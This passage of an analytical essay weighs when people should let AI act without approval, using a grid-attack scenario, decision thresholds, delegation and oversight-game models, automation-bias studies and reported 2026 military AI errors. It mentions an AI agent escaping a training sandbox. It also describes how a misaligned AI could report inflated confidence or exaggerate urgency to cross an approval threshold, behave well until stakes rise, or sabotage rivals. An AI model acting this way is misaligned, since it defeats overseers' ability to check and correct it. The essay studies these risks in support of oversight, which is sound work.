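In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that were due for retirement, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. In 1997 Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel argued in Scientific American that both countries should go much further and physically change their missiles so that nobody could launch them quickly, for example by removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere. A President who received a warning would then have no reason to decide within minutes, because no order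 could take effect that fast.

The usual objection is that such steps could make a crisis worse. If one country began to put its warheads back, the other would have to do the same, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike while its opponent was still unready. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the warheads had stayed in storage.

A country can avoid both problems by keeping its missiles as they are and giving up plans to launch them on a warning alone. It would rely on submarines to retaliate after an attack, as Daryl Kimball's call to abandon prompt retaliation implies. It might lose its land-based missiles, and its leaders and communications would have to survive for it to retaliate. But the President would have hours instead of minutes to decide, and the country would not need an opponent's consent or inspections to make the change.

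The grid company could gain time in the same way. If its engineers separated the regions' control networks, malicious code might take hours instead of seconds to spread. If every hospital had a tested backup generator, a mistaken disconnection would do much less harm.

### Who gains by moving first

AI companies cannot slow down so easily on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent had escaped a training sandbox (an isolated computer environment). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic went public in November and now has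 shareholders to satisfy, which may help explain the difference between 14 days and 60.

The same pressure pushes companies toward deference. Tallinn and Ngo expect that once AIs surpass people at strategy, an AI that never has to wait for a human decision will have a speed advantage over closely supervised rivals. Companies might then hand decisions over to AIs because a competitor had, without meeting any of Greenblatt's conditions. The AIs in charge would still have to stay ahead of other projects, and Greenblatt accepts that this could sometimes mean building systems too capable for anyone to be confident of their alignment. He also suggests that the AIs could gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Sabotaging another country's AI program on the judgment of an AI whose reasoning nobody had followed could start a war.

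A binding agreement would change these incentives, but Tallinn and Ngo note that slowing down together requires either great trust or strong enforcement. Enforcers need something they can measure, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. But companies might get around a limit based on perplexity by using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can improve a model's abilities without improving its score.

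A waiting period avoids the need to measure ability, but somebody has to check which model did which work. Evaluators inside the company could look at its records. They would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, since a model that fixes a fault in the training software helps both safety and capabilities research. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

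None of this yet covers China's developers. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline cannot show that a data center is keeping to a waiting period. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, whereas a training run looks much like any other heavy use of computers from outside. Until inspectors can tell training runs from other computing, each government would have to rely on the other's assurance that its developers are waiting.

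## When acting beats waiting: the calculation

However well the grid company prepares, its engineer may have to choose between cutting off a region and waiting, and either choice can be a mistake. People who would refuse the cutoff and people who would authorize it in advance disagree mainly about which mistake is worse. Simple arithmetic shows how much the decision depends on the answer.

### The break-even rule

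Let p be the probability that the AI is right, meaning that there is an attack and it will spread unless the engineer cuts off the region. Let W be the loss from waiting when the AI is right, and A the loss from acting when it is wrong. Both are extra losses, compared with having made the better choice. On average, waiting costs p × W and acting costs (1 − p) × A. Acting is the better bet when

p × W > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + W).

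Suppose a spreading attack would cost $10 billion more than cutting off the region in time, and a needless blackout would cost $1 billion. The break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%, so the engineer should often act even when the AI is probably wrong. If a needless blackout would cost $100 billion, perhaps because it could bring down neighboring regions, the engineer should act only if p is above about 91%.

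Doctors use the same rule when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace it to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer and write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the grid formula with B in place of W and H in place of A. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

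The rule also explains why refusal is more convincing for nuclear weapons, since submarines could still retaliate later. If the loss from a mistaken launch were 1,000 times the loss from waiting, a President would need to be 99.9% sure before launching. A pilot responding to a collision alarm can be much less sure, because a needless climb does almost no harm.

The formula can also give more weight to causing a death than to failing to prevent one, and Djulbegovic and colleagues do something similar for patients who dread a treatment's side effects more than the disease. In the first grid example, doubling the weight on the harm from a needless blackout would raise the threshold from 9% to 17%. Raising it to 90% would require a weight of 90, and refusing to act whatever the odds would require an infinite one.

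People can also misapply the formula by discounting twice for attacks that would die out on their own. Here p is the chance of an attack that will spread, so W is the full loss. If p were the chance of any attack, W would have to be an average that includes the harmless ones. An engineer who combined the lower probability with this lower average loss would wait too often.

### Why most alarms may be false

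An AI that almost never misses an attack can still be wrong most of the times it reports one. Suppose the AI checks the network once an hour and there is a real attack in one hour out of 10,000, or slightly less than once a year. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. Over a million hours, it would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms would be real, so p is about 9%.

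That is almost exactly the break-even point when a needless blackout costs $1 billion. If real attacks were a tenth as common, p would fall to about 1% and the engineer should wait. If the AI instead raised only one false alarm in a million hours, p would be about 99%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to raise false alarms on no more than one in 100,000 harmless records. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such systems can be.

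*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), which covers attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic, is consistent with this conclusion. When one connection in 1,000 belonged to an attack, only 14% of alerts were correct from a detector set to allow 1% false alarms. At 340 decisions a second, it would raise about 7,400 false alerts an hour. The limit on false alarms mattered far more than the choice of model.

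Test scores can hide how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. *Data4Cyber* (2026) tested detectors on data from simulated power-grid control systems. Two caught every attack, and about 70% of their alarms were real, but they raised alarms in 64% of the cases without an attack. These rates imply that attacks made up about 60% of the test data. If attacks made up one case in 10,000, only about one alarm in 6,400 would be real.

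The grid AI would presumably be much better than these detectors, but the engineer would still need to weigh its alarms against how rare attacks are. A second piece of evidence can help a lot. Suppose the engineer phones a substation, where staff would report strange behavior in 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. Such a report would raise p from 9% to about 47%, as long as the staff relied on different evidence from the AI's.

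### A cheap step that buys time

A holding action, such as cutting only the region's data links, gives the engineer a third choice. Suppose it costs $50 million and would stop a real attack from spreading until experts can find out what is happening. The table compares the choices in billions of dollars, with p at 9% and a needless blackout costing $1 billion.

| Choice | Loss if the attack is real | Loss if the alarm is false | Average loss |
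|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cut off the region | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Cut the data links, if this always works | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cut the data links, if this works half the time | 5.05 on average | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The holding action is much better than waiting or cutting off the region, which are almost equally bad. If it always works, it is the best choice whenever p is between 0.5% and 95%. The engineer no longer needs a good estimate of p, and people who disagree about whether a needless blackout costs $1 billion or $100 billion can still agree on what to do.

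If the holding action works only half the time, the range shrinks to between 1% and about 16%. Above that, the engineer should cut off the region at once, because a real attack is too likely to get through.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same three-way choice in medicine. A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is improbable enough, treat at once if it is probable enough, and order a test if the probability falls in between. The width of that middle range depends on how reliable and risky the test is. A trading halt serves the same purpose for a whole market, though it can also start a rush to sell.

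A holding action can also have hidden harms. Cutting the data links might leave operators unable to see what is happening in the region, which could be what the attacker wanted. The company would need to know beforehand whether this would happen and how often it could repeat the step. An intruder who triggered a $50 million precaution every night would cause $1 billion in losses in under three weeks.

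### Letting a biased expert decide

The break-even rule covers a single request, but the company's board has to decide whether to leave a class of decisions to the AI. The AI may know more than the engineer but may have slightly different goals. Economists have studied this problem with a model that Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977 and published in 1984.

In the model, the principal (the board) can let the agent (the AI) choose a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a region's power to cut. The right number depends on the situation. The agent knows that number, but the principal knows only that it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the right one, so large errors count much more than small ones.

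The agent's *bias*, b, is the gap between the number it prefers and the number the principal would choose with the same knowledge. An AI with a bias of 0.1 cuts 60% of the power when 50% would be right. If the board leaves the choice to the AI, the squared error is always b². If the board chooses blindly, its best guess is 0.5, and the average squared error is 1/12. Delegating is therefore better when b is less than about 0.29, the square root of 1/12.

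With an AI whose bias is 0.1, the board's loss would be 0.01, far less than if it guessed. A bias of 0.4 would raise the loss to 0.16, nearly twice the loss from guessing. The limit of 0.29 depends on how much the board knows. If the right number could lie anywhere in a range twice as wide, the board could tolerate twice as much bias.

The board can do better by limiting the AI's choice. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) restates Holmström's result that the best rule in this setting lets the agent choose freely up to a cap. For an agent biased toward numbers that are too high, the cap is 1 − b. An AI with a bias of 0.4 could then cut at most 60% of the power, and the board's average loss would fall from 0.16 to about 0.075, slightly better than guessing. With the right cap, some delegation beats guessing for any bias below 0.5. This is a good argument for the limits a cautious board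 would write into a permission anyway.

The board could also ask the AI for advice and keep the decision for itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A biased adviser has reason to shade its advice, which makes the advice less useful. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Other models favor a veto because it can discourage an agent from proposing bad projects.

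### When nobody knows the bias

As Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, models like Dessein's assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In Holmström's model, an AI that deliberately made the worst possible cut every time would give the board an average loss of 7/12, seven times the loss from guessing. If the AI could be either perfectly aligned or hostile in this way, the board should delegate without limits only if it thought the chance of hostility was below one in seven. The threshold should be even lower if a hostile AI can behave well until a decision matters enough.

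Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an AI with every decision requires near-perfect alignment. The person must also be willing to adopt the AI's estimates completely, so that if they learn the AI expects at least a certain benefit, they expect at least that much too. Leaving one kind of decision to an AI can make sense under much weaker conditions. For example, people let financial advisers invest their money because the advisers know more, even though they would rather not pay the fees.

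They also consider the AI's *reach*, meaning the options and situations available to it but not to a person. A grid AI that could send instructions to neighboring companies might stop attacks the engineer could not, but it could also cause disputes and failures that would never arise under the engineer. The board would have to judge the AI on these new situations as well as the ones the engineer already faces.

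Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study what to do when an AI may be fully aligned or may have the goal of causing harm. In their example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. A hospital gives the AI a piece of information that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks who needs the treatment. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs it, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group do and nobody in the smaller one. Because this matches the known 40% total, the hospital cannot tell that the report is false, so it treats the whole larger group and helps none of them.

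Their remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need the treatment, and the AI gets information that singles out 1% of them, a lie can lead to the wrong treatment of at most that 1%. But an honest AI can then also help only a few patients. The grid company could similarly let the AI disconnect only small regions. This would limit the damage from an AI with unknown aims, but might not be enough to stop a large attack.

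### When an AI should ask

If an AI will sometimes act alone and sometimes consult a person, someone has to decide when it should do each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and looser requirements for systems that prove reliable.

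*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a mathematical game. At each step, the AI chooses to act on its own ("play") or defer ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses to let things run ("trust") or check ("oversee"). If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the AI's proposed action or shut the system down. In every other case the action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop the AI when it plays.

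In the main version, both players receive the same score. They lose points for every unsafe action and each time the AI asks or the human oversees. In one test, a program has to cross a map on which lava has appeared since its training. The players lose 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so a check takes 0.2 points in total. Leaving aside any loss from a detour, a check is worth making when the chance of an unsafe step is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. This is another break-even rule, with a low threshold because the penalty for checking is small compared with the penalty for an unsafe step.

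The human in this test did not know the way and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. Even so, after training, the two players crossed the map without an unsafe step, with the human checking only 28% of the time. Overman and Bayati then used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant carries out vague requests, such as placing a first trade without being told the amount. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a second language model played the human, and the rules of the test guaranteed that a check would make a risky step safe, a guarantee that an engineer with 90 seconds does not have.

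Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human does not lose. This holds almost by definition when both have the same score, but the guarantee weakens quickly if their scores differ slightly. If each player's score contains a private part of at most κ points per step, a switch to acting alone that benefits the AI could lower the human's total score by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each step carries relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, that limit is 400κ. The real loss may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one.

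The AI may also know things the human does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) examines a simple case in which each side has private information and the human uses only prior beliefs to decide whether to check. Even when the AI knows its action could be harmful, it asks only if the human was already suspicious enough to check. If the human would have said yes anyway, asking lowers the payoff without changing the decision. Such an AI would therefore have no reason to ask an engineer who always approves.

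Asking also takes up human attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes an AI that can search for an answer before asking a person. In one example, it asks at once when the penalty for submitting a question is low, after three failed searches when the penalty is 8 units, and after six when it is 60. During an attack, each failed search uses up some of the time left to decide, so a grid company that wanted its AI to ask early would need to keep an engineer free to answer.

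### Where the numbers come from

In the grid case, the AI supplies many of the numbers these calculations need. If it reports that it is 95% sure, the engineer cannot test that figure in 90 seconds. A misaligned AI that knew the threshold could report a probability above it. It could also exaggerate the damage from waiting, or make the decision window look shorter than it is. The share of its past alarms that investigators had confirmed would be harder to fake, but that figure doesn't account for anything unusual about tonight's alarm.

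There is no agreed dollar value for the worst losses either. Two board members might agree on the facts but put the cost of a needless blackout at $1 billion and $100 billion, because they disagree about how to value the lives of the patients who would die. One would act at a probability of 9%, the other only at 91%. An irreversible loss also prevents people from using what they learn later, which is a reason to set its cost higher than the immediate damage.

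Risks that look small one at a time can add up. Suppose the board approves only actions that have a 99% chance of being right, and each wrong one would be a catastrophe. After 69 such approvals, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 50%. If the company could recover from each loss, the gains from the other approvals might make up for it. But they could not make up for an error that started a war or destroyed the grid for years. If such an error were possible, the board would need to limit the total risk it accepts over a decade, as well as the risk of each action. The risk of waiting also adds up, since each ignored alarm has some chance of being a real attack.

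### The precautionary reply

Some people conclude that nobody should rely on such averages when the stakes are this high. On a strict precautionary view, people should avoid any choice that might lead to catastrophe, however small the probability seems. One advantage of this view is that it doesn't need an estimate of p, so an AI cannot get around it by claiming to be 95% sure. It also allows for the possibility that the board's estimates are badly wrong.

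But in the grid case, waiting might lead to catastrophe too. The whole grid could fail if the attack is real and the region stays connected, or if cutting off the region upsets the balance of supply and demand. A strict rule would forbid both waiting and cutting off the region. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Milder versions do not clearly favor waiting. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That principle could support cutting off the region before anyone was sure of the attack.

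A supporter of precaution could instead compare the worst outcomes and choose the less bad one. If waiting could cause a $10 billion loss and a needless blackout a $1 billion loss, this rule means cutting off the region on any alarm, even one with a one-in-a-million chance of being real. If the blackout would cause a $100 billion loss, the rule means waiting even when an attack is almost certain. To avoid such results, the board would have to ignore very unlikely catastrophes, which would again require an estimate of p.

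## What a person adds in the seconds available

Because the AI supplies many of the numbers in these calculations, the grid company's board might require an engineer to approve each disconnection. This requirement changes the outcome only when the engineer refuses. Refusing prevents harm if the alarm is false but causes harm if the attack is real, so engineers who catch some false alarms may still do more harm than good by also refusing during real attacks.

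Suppose half of all alarms are real, a missed attack costs $10 billion and a needless blackout costs $1 billion. Without engineers, the company would act on every alarm. The engineers reject 20% of false alarms and 5% of real ones. Over 100 alarms, they prevent an average of 10 needless blackouts, saving $10 billion, but let 2.5 attacks spread, which costs $25 billion. The company would do better without them, even though they are four times as likely to reject a false alarm as a real one. If a needless blackout also cost $10 billion, the same engineers would save a net $75 billion. The value of their approval therefore depends on the cost of each kind of error and on how well people in a hurry can tell good advice from bad.

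### How well people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

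People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment that used the same setup for different tasks, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to doubt the AI. An engineer who has to judge an analysis of millions of log entries is probably closer to the people reading hotel reviews.

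Newer AI has not changed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to choose 420 papers on generative AI and extract the numbers from them. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the result agrees with their earlier one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

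The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though it could not show that dividing the work was the cause. In the grid case, this would mean leaving the log entries to the AI and asking the engineer about something engineers know better, such as whether a burst of commands looks like ordinary maintenance.

### Deciding against the clock

Automation bias can cause errors of *omission*, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of *commission*, in which a person follows a machine's bad advice. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment.

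Most experiments on AI advice let people take as long as they like. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a deadline on 316 people solving logic puzzles online. In each puzzle, they used a set of written rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Some participants saw the AI's advice straight away, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer.

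| | Accuracy without timer | Accuracy with timer | Matched poor advice without timer | Matched poor advice with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Accuracy here includes half credit for the second-best medicine. The last two columns show how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best.

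With the timer, people who saw the advice first were much more likely to follow poor advice. Their accuracy hardly fell, because they also benefited from the good advice. They did far better than people who faced the timer without AI. Answering first gave some protection against poor advice but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found no clear increase in reliance on poor advice, perhaps because participants alternated between timed and untimed puzzles and carried their hurried habits into the untimed ones. They also cite a study in which people who had less time to reconsider their first answer usually relied on the AI less. Both results would make sense if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer came first. If so, the engineer should phone the substation before reading the AI's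 summary.

The participants in these puzzles had nothing at stake and no special knowledge of the subject. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in 10 or 7 seconds. Participants then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

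People given advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure how easily people change their minds, which can be good when the advice is right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell that the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its bad advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Telling participants that the adviser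 had been thoroughly tested made the cadets change their answers nearly twice as often, but made hardly any difference to the comparison group.

Military training may explain the cadets' better judgment, but the study cannot prove it, because participants were not randomly assigned to training and the cadets took the test three years after the comparison group. The cadets were no better than that group at accepting correct advice. Their task was much easier to check than the engineer's, because they had a picture of the aircraft and a guide to its wings and tail.

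An AI's good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An engineer who has seen the grid AI get 50 alarms right may look less closely at the 51st.

### Explanations that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. If it doesn't show the route, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the route, the person can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

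Most explanations in experiments instead show which facts influenced the AI most, for example by highlighting words in a hotel review. They may describe the AI's reasoning accurately without showing whether its answer is right. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI did better than people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but they did equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the results by their own judgment, so other researchers might sort some of them differently.

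The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues seem to conflict about explanations. The first found that they made no significant difference, while the second linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Explanations can produce such gains just by persuading people to accept the answers of an AI that is better than they are, in which case they would be equally persuasive when the AI was wrong.

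A summary telling the engineer that "unusual network traffic" was the main sign of an attack would resemble the highlighted words. A report that a particular switch had opened three times in the last minute without an order would be more useful, because someone at the substation could confirm it. But even if that report were false, there might still be an attack, just as a maze may have a way through even if the AI has drawn the wrong one.

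### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter coming to attack. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending toward them. The large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive readings on a smaller display, during a battle, to tell whether the plane was climbing.

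Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which the system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. "Rejected" may be too strong, because the inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort what they saw, which differs from reading the altitude correctly and disbelieving it. Expectations aboard the Vincennes made accurate data look like an attack, whereas Stanislav Petrov's expectations about how a war would begin had made him doubt a false alarm.

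In a few seconds, a person can check whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that information was already available on the ship. An arrow next to the aircraft's symbol showing its direction might have helped more than another officer.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

People caught an AI's mistake in 2026, during the American war with Iran, after it nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's September 18 report, which cited four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion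 into a standard intelligence report.

The report looked like any other, and commanders began preparing an interception. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report had been "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

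No official account has confirmed this. Schuler says that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear what made the officials take a second look, so their discovery may have been routine or luck.

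If the account is right, the officials succeeded because they went back to the evidence instead of judging the finished report. They also had time, since aircraft and a boarding team take a while to get into position. The analyst, who was the first human check, had missed the error and passed on the chatbot's conclusion. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before and that the armed forces had no common standard for catching them.

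### The school in Minab

The missiles hit the elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. Reports of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, and a United Nations mission put it at 157. Donald Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. ProPublica reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in this war. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US officials told the New York Times that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. In September the military had still not officially acknowledged this.

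News reports broadly agree that the targeting information was out of date. The school had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated them by 2016, according to satellite images cited by Air Force Times, and the school had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

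AI's role is less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who gave several causes. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), these included old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. AI was therefore one cause among several, a weaker finding than Erfan's headline suggests. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The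 article also reports retired general David Petraeus's opinion that a person made the final decision.

Even if a person did decide, the review may have added little. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They would have been checking the target against the same outdated records that had made it a target, much as the Patriot crew's check partly repeated the evidence their system had already used. A careful review would also have needed many people. The Decoder reports that the AI suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, which would have given one person working around the clock 86 seconds for each.

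Someone could have found the mistake by comparing satellite images from different years or by searching for schools in the area. Neither check would have required understanding Maven, but both would have taken longer than a glance. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That should help if the AI draws on new images or public sources, but an AI that consulted the old database would probably have approved the school as a target too.

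### Whether to require human oversight at all

Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Officials who assume otherwise will feel safe adopting algorithms they should reject. When something goes wrong, the companies that sold the algorithm and the officials who chose it will also face less blame, because a person was supposed to be watching.

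The first part of this argument fits much of the experimental evidence, and the second resembles Madeleine Clare Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone. In the grid case, the board might buy a less reliable AI because an engineer will approve each disconnection.

The best reply is that most experiments measure average accuracy on ordinary questions, while oversight is often meant to prevent a few terrible mistakes. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent one unnecessary war. The officials who halted the boarding may have prevented one, which a study of hotel reviews would not have predicted. The averages also include many people with no training or special knowledge, and the cadets' results suggest that some groups do much better.

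This reply is an argument for oversight by people who have some real means of finding the error. It gives little support to a rule that only requires a human to approve, since the decision in Minab may have satisfied such a rule. Rare, terrible mistakes are also hard to study, so a company that relies on its engineers to catch them depends on an ability that few experiments have tested.

### Giving the engineer a real chance to refuse

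The grid company could improve the engineer's chances by asking a question that can be answered in 90 seconds. The engineer has little hope of judging whether the analysis is correct in that time, but can phone the substation and ask whether staff there see switches moving without orders. The company would have to choose the question in advance, keep someone at the other end of the line and decide what the engineer should do if nobody answers.

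The engineer also needs the authority to act on the answer. The copilot over Überlingen pointed out the collision alarm's instruction but lacked the authority to act on it. If a company punishes engineers whenever a refusal turns out badly, they will learn to approve. It could instead promise to judge them by whether they asked the agreed question and acted on the answer.

Engineers also need practice refusing, which they won't get if every recommendation in training is correct. The company could include unannounced false alarms in its drills, some as convincing as a real attack, and record how often engineers refuse false alarms and how often they refuse real ones. With those two rates and its own estimates of the costs, the board could repeat the calculation for 100 alarms and see whether requiring approval does more good than harm.

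Engineers will probably perform better in drills than in a real emergency, because they know that false alarms are coming and that no hospital will lose power. If they approve nearly everything even in drills, the board should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It would do better to limit what the AI can disconnect or to give the engineer more than 90 seconds.

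## Whether a judge who cannot follow the argument can still pick the right answer

Even with several minutes, the engineer could not follow an analysis of millions of log entries. But the engineer might be able to read two AI systems' arguments about it and work out which was right. How realistic this is depends partly on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, and AI safety researchers disagree about this.

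### Is checking easier than producing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He considers a *pivotal act*, an action decisive enough to save the world in this way. In his view, if people cannot already perform the act themselves, the AI must be relying on facts they do not know, so they cannot work out where its plan leads. If people could foresee all of an AI's effects, it would have to be much weaker than they are in the field where it was acting.

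He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not know the physics that makes the air come out cold. That person could still switch the machine on and feel the air, but nobody can safely test an irreversible act by carrying it out.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that AI could permanently disempower humanity, but he calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development, though he appeals to practical experience and does not argue the point at length. He also denies that safety depends on a single pivotal act, since AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing safety research and demonstrating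 the risks convincingly. If so, people would have to check many modest results instead of one enormous plan.

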